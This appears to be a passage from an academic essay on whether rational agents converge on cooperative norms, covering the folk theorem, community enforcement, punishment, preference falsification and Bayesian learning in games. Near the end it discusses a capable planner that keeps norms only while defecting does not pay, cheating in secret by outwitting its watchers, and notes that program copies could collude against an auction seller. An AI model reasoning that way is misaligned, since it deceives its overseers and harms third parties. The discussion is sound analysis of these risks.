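A set of average payoffs (v₁, …, vₙ) is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of their actions, and individually rational if vᵢ > mᵢ for every player i. The weight players give to the next round, δ, can stand for the chance that there will be one. For any feasible and individually rational payoffs, there is a threshold below 1 such that, whenever δ exceeds it, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium in which each player i averages vᵢ per round. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that players would find it worthwhile to carry out each threat if the occasion arose.

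To make the threats credible, Fudenberg and Maskin had to give the punishers a reason to punish. In their proof for three or more players, everyone follows the agreed actions until somebody deviates. The others then hold the deviator to the minimax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, even if this hurts them too. Afterwards, the players move to an outcome that gives each punisher a small bonus. Anyone who refuses to punish loses the bonus and becomes the next target.

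This works only if the players can reward one person without rewarding everyone. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive identical payoffs. Their minimax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below ¼, because any bonus for the punishers would also go to the deviator. Two-player games do not need this condition, since the players can punish each other at the same time.

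In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the minimax payoff is 0, because a player can always defect and the partner can always withhold help. Full cooperation, which gives each player 2, is therefore one of many outcomes that the theorem allows. In another, Ben always cooperates while Ann cooperates in only two rounds out of five, which a shared lottery picks. Ann averages 2.6 and Ben 0.2. If any departure ends all cooperation, Ben can save 1 by defecting now but gives up 0.2 in every later round, so he keeps to the arrangement when:

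0.2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 5/6.

Equal cooperation needs a δ of only one third, so the unequal arrangement requires a longer relationship. But if the pair expects to meet more than six times, both arrangements are stable, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the fairer one.

The theorem also suggests that active penalties can support worse norms than refusing help can, because they let people do one another more harm. In the donation game, the worst a partner can do is leave a player with nothing, so no equilibrium can leave anyone worse off on average than they would be alone. The ten neighbours in the first example can reduce a person's payoff to −2 by penalising them whatever they do. A useless norm that leaves everyone with −1 is better than that, so patient players can sustain it.

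Uncertainty about other players does not much narrow the range of possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin also considered games with a known last round, in which cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma normally unravels from the end. A small chance that an opponent is "crazy", and will punish even against their own interest, can prevent this. But by varying the kind of craziness, Fudenberg and Maskin could support almost any outcome that the infinitely repeated game allows, so uncertainty can sustain uncooperative norms as well as cooperative ones.

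### Enforcement among strangers

In the standard theorem, the same players meet in every round and see everything that happens. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended it to communities whose members change partners. He found that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only their own experience.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) explains how defection can spread through a community. Each person cooperates until a partner defects against them, then defects against everyone. Defection therefore spreads from person to person until it harms whoever started it. At first, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round, so defection takes only about twice as long to spread through a million people as through a thousand.

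However, the threat fails if a few people defect no matter what. Wolitzky reports a result from his work with Takuo Sugaya, in which each player has a small, fixed chance of being one of these defectors. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs then fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient the others are. There are already so many defectors that one more makes hardly any difference, so nobody has much reason to cooperate. Recognising one's partners helps only if each pair meets often. But if partners can also tell each other what they think of everyone else, cooperation becomes possible again, which fits the importance of gossip in the models of reputation.

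Kandori's other main result is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with conduct. "Mutually beneficial" is a weak requirement because it means only that everyone does better than their minimax payoff.

Dal Bó (2007), in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality*, illustrates this with a king and three serfs who meet in random pairs. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator loses 3. The king always defects, and the serfs always cooperate, including with him. If anyone departs from this pattern, all cooperation ends. The king gets 4 every round. A serf meets the king one time in three and another serf otherwise, which averages:

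(−3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1/3.

A serf who defected against the king would save 3 at once but lose the other serfs' cooperation, which is not worthwhile when δ is at least 0.9. The community's enforcement makes the greater inequality possible. A king with a single serf could get no more than 2.8, because that serf would have no one else's cooperation to lose.

Everyone in this example is better off than if everyone defected, so the norm counts as cooperative by that standard. But the four people get 5 in total, and they would get 8 if the king cooperated too. An agent that joined as a serf and did what the community approved of would be following a self-interested strategy and would still be exploited.

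Evidence from Kenya suggests that disapproval affects what people contribute, but mostly within groups. Wolitzky describes a study by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, who read the minutes of school committees in the rural west. Committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and their schools had less money. The study is correlational, but in experiments in Uganda, people gave more to members of their own ethnic group than to others only when the recipient could see who was giving, as one would expect if they feared disapproval more than they cared about the recipient.

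### Who pays for the punishment

If imposing a penalty lowers a neighbour's own payoff by 0.1, each neighbour would rather leave it to the others. In the example with ten neighbours, the norm collapses once five or more do this, because people then no longer lose by breaking it. Threatening to punish these second-order free-riders repeats the problem, since someone must then punish those who don't carry out the threat.

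Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, reject three common answers. A state can do the punishing, but people cooperated before states existed. Punishing might take nothing from the punisher, but even the smallest loss brings the problem back. People might also punish those who fail to punish, and so on without end. This is logically sound, but Henrich and Boyd doubt that people behave this way.

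Their own answer is that people tend to copy whatever is most common as well as whatever is most successful. In their model, α is the weight, from 0 to 1, of conformity relative to copying success. Without punishment, conformity can maintain cooperation only if α exceeds one half, but conformity that strong would prevent any new practice from spreading, however good. Conformity can maintain punishment much more easily. When nearly everyone cooperates, people need to punish only mistakes, so those who never punish do only slightly better than those who do.

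If a community punishes at i levels, where the second level consists of punishing people who failed to punish, and so on, the conformity it needs is approximately:

α = (e × k/p) × (N × e)^(i − 1).

Here e is the chance that a person fails by mistake to do what they intended, k is how much a person loses by imposing a penalty, p is the size of the penalty and N is the size of the group. With e = 0.02, k = 0.1, p = 0.2 and N = 10, the required α is about 0.01 for one level of punishment and about 0.002 for two. Each extra level lowers the required α as long as the group averages less than one mistake per round. Once punishment at the top level is stable, it makes punishing at the level below worthwhile, and so on down to following the norm itself.

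This formula does not include the norm's benefit to the group. Conformity therefore solves the problem of who will punish equally well for useless and useful norms. Henrich and Boyd point out that a population in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable.

Other answers reduce what punishers lose by punishing. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles proposed in 2010 that punishers first signal their willingness and act only if enough others do the same. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes their model. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004) that people can also punish by refusing to help. They lose nothing by refusing if the community excuses justified refusals, as it does under simple standing.

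A community can also pay its punishers. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group of 20 people who can each contribute 1 to a common pool. Monitors share a fifth of the pool. Each monitor makes five checks, at a cost of 0.1 each, and imposes a fine of 1 whenever a check finds a defector. A defector's expected fine is 0.25 per monitor, so contributing is the better choice only if there are more than four monitors. But five monitors earn back the cost of their checks only if at least 13 people contribute, so a group that starts with no contributors tends to stay that way.

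Anagnou and colleagues found that fewer cooperators were needed to start the institution when people misjudged the expected fine at random, even though their errors were unbiased. Uncertainty helped people establish a rule in this case, but that does not show the rule is worth having. In the payoff equations as written, the group divides the pool without increasing it, so when everyone contributes, each ordinary contributor puts in 1 and gets back 0.8.

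Bowles and Gintis propose in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* that many people are predisposed to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even though punishers do worse than members who don't punish. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that competition between groups could preserve this predisposition, because punishers lose very little when defectors are rare. Cooperators lose the same amount however many others cooperate, so competition between groups is less able to preserve cooperation without punishment.

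Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that punishment can evolve without competition between groups. In their simulations, punishers could let some offences pass, free-riders who had been punished could start contributing, and people belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishment evolved under these conditions because punishers benefited from the contributors they gained. If this is why people punish, they have more reason to enforce norms that benefit themselves than norms that benefit people who cannot punish anyone.

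People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same common-pot experiment in 16 places around the world. Participants could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In some places they punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. This sometimes cancelled the increase in contributions that punishment otherwise produced.

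### Norms that few people want

A norm can survive even if most of the people who enforce it would rather not have it. People's choices can mislead others about what they want, just as choices mislead people about the world in an informational cascade.

Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy studied this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009). In one experiment, participants tasted wine and saw ratings, apparently from the rest of their group, that conflicted with what they could taste. Many went along with the group, and those who did then publicly criticised the lone dissenter. A second experiment, in which participants judged an academic text, had the same result. In a third, people who saw someone enforce a norm took this as a sign that the enforcer sincerely believed in it.

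Willer and his colleagues concluded that people enforce norms they dislike to make their own compliance look genuine. This gives second-order free-riders a reason to punish, but it also makes disapproval a potentially poor guide to what people want. A newcomer watching the wine tasters would learn which opinion was safe to express, but very little about the quality of the wine.

An earlier simulation, *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), by Damon Centola, Willer and Macy, suggests when such norms spread. A few fanatics supported a norm that the vast majority opposed but might follow and enforce under pressure. The norm never took over when everyone could see everyone else, but when people could see only their immediate neighbours, it could become established around a few fanatics and spread. Even a few links between distant parts of the network could prevent this. An agent that can observe only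 a small part of its community therefore has more reason to doubt the approval it sees.

The economist Timur Kuran calls concealing one's real views "preference falsification". He described its consequences in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), and gave an example in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Ten people dislike a regime to different degrees, and each will oppose it openly once a certain percentage of the group does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, but that is only 10% of the group, so nobody joins. If one person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, that person joins too. This brings the total to 20%, which is enough for the next person to join, and the process continues until nine of the ten are protesting.

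A norm that looks secure may therefore be close to collapse. Compliance does not show how many people would abandon the norm if others did. The two populations behave identically until the protest starts, so an outsider has no way to tell which one is close to collapse, and members cannot easily tell either.

Some real norms seem to depend on this kind of mistake. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of their participants in Riyadh what the others had said. About 32% of these men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Most men in both groups did not sign up, so mistaken beliefs about other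 people's approval explain only part of the men's behaviour.

These norms at least began with somebody's preference. Researchers have also trained artificial agents that learn to enforce wholly arbitrary rules.

### Whether competition removes harmful norms

If almost any norm can be stable, cooperative norms may still become common because communities that have them do better. Richerson (2003) applies the term group selection to selection on heritable differences at any level above the individual, which includes differences in culture. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a group that follows a norm gets an average payoff of approximately:

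(1 − e) × (B − C − eN(k + p(1 + i))),

where B is the benefit that each person's compliance brings to the group and C is what compliance costs that person. A group with no norm gets 0. With C = 1, one level of punishment and the other values used above, the norm must bring the group more than 1.1 to make it richer than a group without one. B has no effect on whether the norm survives within a group, but it matters when groups compete.

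Richer groups may grow faster or win wars. People may also imitate more successful neighbours, and Henrich and Boyd think that this imitation can spread a norm fairly quickly from a single group. All of these processes require groups to remain different, which migration tends to prevent. Conformity helps preserve the differences because newcomers adopt local habits. In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (2009), Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath found that about 8% of the variation in cultural values lay between neighbouring countries, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. Competition between groups therefore has much more variation to select from in culture than in genes.

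Competition between groups can still be very slow to replace norms. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate its speed in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). Between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared in each generation, depending on the region, usually because the survivors scattered and joined other groups. At these rates, a single beneficial trait would need 500 to 1,000 years to replace its alternative. A harmful norm could last for many lifetimes before such competition removed it, and circumstances might change before then.

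Individuals can switch groups much faster than whole groups disappear. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran an experiment with 30 rounds. Before each round, participants chose between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end, over 90% were in it, and they contributed nearly everything they had. Most newcomers began contributing as soon as they joined, and many also began to punish.

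But these participants could see what both groups earned and could switch freely. *Voting with your feet* (Boyd and Richerson, 2009) models people who tend to move to better-off societies and adopt their customs. If local customs are strong enough to preserve the differences between societies, the customs that attract migrants become more common but never eliminate the others. If migration is strong enough to overwhelm local customs, the result also depends on the societies' initial sizes, so a large society with worse customs can prevail.

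If competition has favoured cooperative norms for long enough, most societies should now praise cooperative conduct. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), using ethnographic records of 60 societies. They looked for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting others' property. Of the 962 moral judgments of such behaviour in the records, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly because it showed they feared no one.

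This is strong evidence that people in very different places approve of cooperation. However, the researchers looked for cooperative acts and checked whether people praised them, so they did not measure how many harmful acts the same societies praised. A society might value returning favours and also demand blood feuds. The records also mostly describe general attitudes, and people who praise fairness can still disagree about who is entitled to a share. Finally, the societies could influence each other and were all human, so their agreement does not show that other kinds of agents would reach the same norms.

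Some of the seven behaviours also benefit certain people at the expense of others. Deferring to superiors may prevent fights, but it would also keep Dal Bó's king in power. If a society prospers while exploiting a minority, competition with other societies gives it little reason to stop, and the minority may be unable to leave.

Outsiders can fare even worse, since a group may succeed by taking what they have. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated early human groups in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). In their model, generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards others could evolve only together, because hostile groups started wars and groups with generous members won them.

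## Whether rational learners converge, and on what

Competition between groups can favour cooperative norms without anyone understanding what the norms are for. The third step of the argument is the stronger claim that a rational agent would arrive at such norms by itself. Game theorists have tested claims of this kind on players who reason without error, do not know what their partners will do, and learn from what they see.

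### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

If two selfish players know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma they will play, and each is certain that the other is selfish, they never cooperate. Both defect in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about a partner can lead selfish players to cooperate. In one of their models, a player thinks there is a small chance that the partner can only play tit for tat. Two selfish players then cooperate in all but a limited number of rounds. The limit depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game.

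A simplified version shows why. Ann is selfish, and Ben knows it. Ben is probably selfish too, but with probability p he is an unforgiving reciprocator, who cooperates until Ann defects and then always defects. They have n rounds left of the donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, and neither has defected yet.

If Ann defects now, she gets at most 3 in total, because a reciprocator will never cooperate with her again and a selfish Ben will have no reason to. Suppose that she instead cooperates until Ben defects, or until the last round if he never does. With a reciprocator, she earns 2 in each round but the last and 3 in the last, which comes to 2n + 1. With a selfish Ben, the worst that can happen is that he defects at once, and she loses 1. She should therefore cooperate if:

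p(2n + 1) − (1 − p) > 3, which simplifies to n > 2/p − 1.

If p is 10%, Ann cooperates whenever at least 20 rounds remain, however she expects a selfish Ben to behave.

A selfish Ben can work this out. Defecting gets him 3, but Ann then learns that he is selfish and neither cooperates again. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round gets him 2 + 3 = 5, provided that Ann is still cooperating then. So he cooperates whenever at least 21 rounds remain. In a game of 100 rounds, two selfish players will cooperate for at least the first 80. If p is only 1%, they will cooperate for at least the first 800 rounds of a game of 1,000.

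Cooperation can last much longer than these minimums. When p is above one third, both players cooperate until two rounds are left. A selfish Ben defects in the second-to-last round, and Ann defects in the last. Over ten rounds, Ann then earns 15 and Ben 19, whereas both would have earned nothing if she had been certain that he was selfish. She knows that a selfish partner would pretend to be a reciprocator, and she cooperates because he will keep pretending for most of the game.

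James Andreoni and John Miller found some support for this account in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: Experimental Evidence* (1993). Participants did more to build a cooperative reputation when they were told there was a 50% chance that their partner was a computer playing tit for tat. Some participants also seemed altruistic, so a selfish player had good reason to suspect that a partner might be altruistic.

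Ann's doubt is risk in Knight's sense, not radical uncertainty, because she has a complete list of the kinds of person Ben could be and a probability for each. Ben also has to know how likely she thinks he is to be a reciprocator, or he cannot tell how long it is worth pretending to be one.

Different doubts would also lead to different behaviour. If Ann thought that Ben might be an unconditional cooperator, this would give her no reason to cooperate, because she could earn 3 a round by defecting against such a partner. Ben might instead be a demanding partner, who defects in every third round and stops cooperating altogether if Ann ever defects. Ann averages 1 a round if she goes along with this, so she should do so if the game is long enough. A selfish Ben would rather have this reputation than a reciprocator's, because it earns him 7/3 a round instead of 2.

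Fudenberg and Maskin showed that almost any outcome can be supported by varying the doubts players have about one another. These doubts probably depend on whom people have met or heard about. Selfish agents who live among reciprocators may therefore imitate them, but this does not explain where the reciprocators came from.

### Learning to predict each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, models an infinitely repeated game in which players may start with different beliefs about the strategies others will use throughout the game. Each player chooses the best reply to their own beliefs and revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Players see all past actions and know their own payoffs, but they don't need to know anyone else's.

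Kalai and Lehrer proved that players eventually predict each other almost perfectly if each assigns some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using, a condition known as a "grain of truth". The players then behave nearly as they would in an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Even a very small grain of truth is enough for a learner to come to predict well, because each observation shifts belief towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard result that if a learner initially gives the truth probability w, its expected prediction errors over the entire future add up to at most −log₂ w bits. For a player who gave the truth one chance in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits. Giving a probability of one half to something that was certain to happen counts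 as one bit of error, so the player could do this about ten times in total.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from Kalai and Lehrer's paper. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until a set date or until their partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Some players have no set date and defect only after their partner does. The best reply to any beliefs about such players is another strategy of the same kind, so everyone's beliefs can contain a grain of truth.

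Suppose that two players in the donation game, with a 90% chance of another round, each give a 1% probability to the partner having no date for defecting. If the partner does have a date, they expect it to arrive in any given round with a probability of 10%. Both find it worthwhile to cooperate. After 44 rounds of cooperation, each thinks the partner is about as likely to have no date as to have one, and after 100 rounds each is 99.7% sure there is no date. If they had given this possibility zero probability, they would still put the chance of defection in the next round at 10% after a thousand rounds of unbroken cooperation.

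Now suppose they initially expect the date to arrive with 50% probability in each round. Waiting is then too risky, so both defect in the first round and forever afterwards. Their beliefs also contain a grain of truth and quickly become accurate. But they earn nothing, whereas lasting cooperation would have earned each of them 20 on average. The threshold between the two outcomes is an initial probability of a little over 40%.

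Neither pair has reasoned badly. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem shows only that players will reach some equilibrium. By the folk theorem, patient players have a great many equilibria. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* notes that even when players deduce what to do from shared beliefs and common knowledge of each other's rationality, it is still unclear which of several equilibria they would choose. Rationality therefore helps agents learn which norm their community follows, but does not make that norm a good one.

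Learning can also stop too early when agents must discover the payoffs themselves. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that believes any change in its behaviour would be disastrous. It never tries anything else, so it never sees evidence against the belief. Similarly, a rational person who believes that eating a forbidden food is fatal, and has seen nothing to contradict this, will keep avoiding the food.

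An agent can avoid this trap by experimenting. Wyeth and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling can approach an equilibrium even in a game they do not know. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring more credible ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. But a community may disapprove of people who experiment with its norms, and a single experiment could damage an agent's reputation for a long time.

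### How hard it is to have a grain of truth

Giving the truth some small probability can be hard because what is true depends on how the players respond to their beliefs. Suppose Ann lists the strategies that Ben might use and works out her best reply. If her reply is not on Ben's list of what she might do, he can add it. This changes his best reply, which may not be on Ann's list. She then has to add it, and her reply may change again. Each list needs to already contain the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on the other list.

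John Nachbar showed how hard this is in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997). His theorem applies to games like matching pennies, in which Ann and Ben each choose a side of a coin, and Ann wins if they choose the same side and Ben wins if they do not. Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- Each player can learn to predict any strategy in the set.
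- The set includes simple variations on its members, such as a strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For each strategy that randomises, the set also includes a strategy that does not, and that only takes actions the first would take with at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

If Ben can learn to predict a pattern in Ann's choices, he can beat it, so Ann will want a pattern that he is not equipped to learn, and Ben will want the same against her. The theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues state it, does not cover games in which one action is best in a single round whatever the other player does, such as the donation game, where that action is defecting. But an agent under radical uncertainty may not know whether it is playing such a game.

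Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a more pessimistic result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They changed the payoffs of a game like matching pennies by small random amounts. A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff, and the changes leave no chance of an exact tie, so the players never randomise. If Ben learned to predict Ann's choices, he would exploit them, and Ann would be choosing badly. So either the players fail to learn or they fail to respond rationally to what they have learned. Real agents can seldom know each other's payoffs exactly, so this problem is not confined to unusual cases.

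Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein addressed this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They assumed that every agent can consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about how likely any program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the oracle itself. Such a program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, making any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by choosing between the two answers at random, with equal probability. Both outputs are then equally likely, so neither answer is wrong.

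With an oracle like this, they could define a set of possible environments broad enough to include other agents that reason about the same set. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on agents that use Thompson sampling. Their own paper proves a solution for purely Bayesian players in known repeated games. The strategies in this solution do not meet Nachbar's third condition. Foster and Young's result also does not apply to them, because the oracle can make two expected payoffs exactly equal and the theory does not allow arbitrary changes to the payoffs.

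These proofs show that rational agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but it is less clear that any real agents would. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle better and better, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. Approximating the oracle is harder than computing an equilibrium of a finite game, which is already difficult.

All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. If so, the agents would need something in common before they could learn to predict each other, but the argument is supposed to explain how a rational agent could find a community's norms without already having something in common with its members.

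### What is left without a common prior

The result by Kreps and colleagues requires a common prior, meaning the players start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, explains that most theories of games with private information share this requirement because they build on John Harsanyi's 1967–68 work. No common prior is defensible when people cannot agree on the probabilities, for example those of energy prices over the next 25 years.

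Ghoroghi suggests a weaker rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. The agent considers a set of probability distributions and works out the expected payoff of each act under each distribution. It then chooses the act whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

This rule can make an agent less cooperative. Suppose a relationship will last ten rounds, and the partner is either a conditional cooperator or a constant defector. The agent can only place the probability of a conditional cooperator between zero and one half. Its lowest expected payoff is −1 if it cooperates until the partner defects and 0 if it defects throughout, so it defects, even though cooperating would be better at any probability above one in eighteen.

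Another cautious rule, minimax regret, leads to the opposite choice. An agent following this rule, which Savage discussed in 1951, minimises its largest possible regret, the difference between what it earns and what the best choice in hindsight would have earned. Cooperating with a constant defector earns 1 less than defecting, a regret of 1. Defecting against a conditional cooperator earns 3 when cooperating would have earned 20, a regret of 17. The agent therefore cooperates.

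If the neighbours might impose a penalty of 2 on anyone who defects, the lowest payoff from defecting falls to −2, so an agent following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would cooperate. It would obey a useless norm for the same reason. Both rules lead an agent to avoid the worst possibilities it considers, but under radical uncertainty it may not know which possibilities to consider.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not require a common prior, so it holds even when agents start with different beliefs. But each agent must still assign some probability to what the others will actually do, and an agent that cannot list the possibilities is not guaranteed to do so.

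### Agents that reason alike

In all of these models, players treat their own choice as separate from the choices others make at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues instead study "embedded" agents, which regard themselves as part of the world they are trying to predict and so form beliefs about their own actions as well as everyone else's. If such an agent thinks its partner reasons as it does, its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

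Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability s that its partner will do exactly what it does. Otherwise, it regards the partner's choice as independent of its own. Choosing to cooperate then makes it more confident, by s, that the partner will cooperate. On this reasoning, cooperation is worthwhile if:

s × b > c, or s > c/b.

In the running example, the agent cooperates if s is greater than one third, even in a single anonymous meeting. In the simplest models of repeated play and reputation, the same threshold applies to the chance of another round and to the chance that a partner knows one's reputation, but there cooperation causes others to cooperate later.

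Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, while causal decision theorists hold that it should consider only the act's effects. In a single meeting where both players choose at once, neither can influence the other, so a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it opens new routes to cooperation. They also think it matches current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Their results therefore depend on one contested view of rationality.

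In one of their examples, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma but care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives this a probability α at the start and otherwise treats the other's strategy as independent of its own. Their moves always match, which makes the copy hypothesis more credible. With the payoffs in the example, cooperation becomes the better choice after k rounds of mutual defection if:

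α > m/(1 + m),

where m is the probability that an independently chosen strategy would have defected in all k rounds. Suppose α is 1%, and an independent partner would defect in each round with a probability of one half. The agents defect for seven rounds and then cooperate forever. But if they think that at least 2% of independent partners defect forever, no number of matching defections will persuade them, and they never cooperate. Both outcomes are equilibria of the kind that Meulemans and colleagues define, so the agents' initial beliefs again decide which one they reach.

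Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α. A description of a world with two identical agents is roughly half as long as one of a world with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that prefers simple explanations should take seriously the hypothesis that the other agent is its copy. This argument is more persuasive for two copies of one computer program than for agents with different histories and aims. They also prove that idealised agents can have a grain of truth, but these agents reason about every computable world, which no real agent can do.

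These agents can cooperate without anyone approving or disapproving, but their cooperation may not benefit people unlike them. For example, two copies of a program bidding against each other at an auction both gain if both bid low, but the seller loses.

### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that much work on making AI systems behave ethically depends, often implicitly, on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the assumption that rational agents would come to share a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. Leibo and colleagues consider the assumption doubtful and unnecessary. They recommend treating lasting disagreement as normal, letting communities adapt systems to their own norms, and dividing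 authority among many centres.

The results on rational learning mostly support their doubts. Kalai and Lehrer's players come to agree about what will happen, but they keep their different payoffs and can settle into different equilibria in different places. Robert Aumann proved a stronger result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which is that if two people start with the same prior and their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. But this result depends on the common prior, and it covers only beliefs about facts, so two people who agree completely about what a law will do can still disagree about whether they want it.

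A defender of convergence can give up the claim of a single ethics and still keep most of the argument, as long as the norms agents adopt are cooperative. An agent that does what its community approves of will follow different norms in different communities, so we should expect moral diversity if many agents follow this rule.

People who disagree about particular norms may still agree about how to settle their disagreements. The proposal by Leibo and colleagues seems to rely on this, since communities with different values can manage their conflicts peacefully only if they accept some of the same procedures. Ghoroghi draws on an explanation of such agreement from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. When people choose general, long-lasting rules, they cannot foresee which side of future disputes they will be on, so they have a reason to choose rules they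 could accept from any position.

Dal Bó's example of the king and three serfs shows how uncertainty can lead people to prefer cooperation. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would prefer full cooperation, because they would expect 2 a round if everyone cooperated and 1.25 under the norm that lets the king defect. Someone who could not assign any probabilities, and judged each norm only by its worst position, would also prefer full cooperation. But the king already knows that he is king, and would lose half of his income by agreeing to it.

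## Whether a capable planner would keep the norm when breaking it pays

Most of the agents described so far follow the norm because of what others will do for them or to them. An agent could also value following the norm for its own sake. The two kinds of agent behave alike until they can gain by breaking the norm.

Suppose two players in the donation game have a 90% chance of playing again after each round, and the partner will never cooperate again after discovering a defection. An agent that cooperates earns 2 now and can expect 18 more in later rounds. If it defects once, it earns 3 now and loses the 18 only if the partner finds out, which happens with probability d. Defecting is worthwhile if 18d is less than 1, so an agent that follows the norm only as a means will break it whenever d is below about 5.6%. An agent that dislikes defecting as much as it would dislike losing 1.5 will cooperate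 even when d is zero. But even an agent that values the norm in this way will defect if the gain is large enough.

### The sensible knave

David Hume described the first kind of agent in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admitted that such a person would be hard to convince. He wrote that honest people feel revulsion at the knave's reasoning and value a clear conscience, but these feelings give a knave who lacks them no reason to be honest.

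Hume also observed that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to give in to some temptation and lose their reputation entirely. Their mistake is one of judgment, and under Heiner's condition an agent does better to keep the rule only if it judges exceptions poorly. In the earlier example, half of all meetings last one round and half last ten. An agent that recognises 99% of the single meetings and misjudges only 1% of the long ones gains 0.41 per meeting by making exceptions. Such an agent could also separate useful advice from altruistic demands, which Simon's docile people could not do.

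However, a planner that wants to cheat in secret has to outwit the people watching it, and this gets no easier if they become more capable along with it. The knave's reasoning is therefore most worrying in an agent much more capable than its community.

### Wanting approval for its own sake

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed a modern version of the objection in essays published in 2025 and 2026. He argues that an ideal planner never needs to want approval for its own sake, because it can achieve at least as much by acting as though it wants approval when that serves its goals and stopping when it does not.

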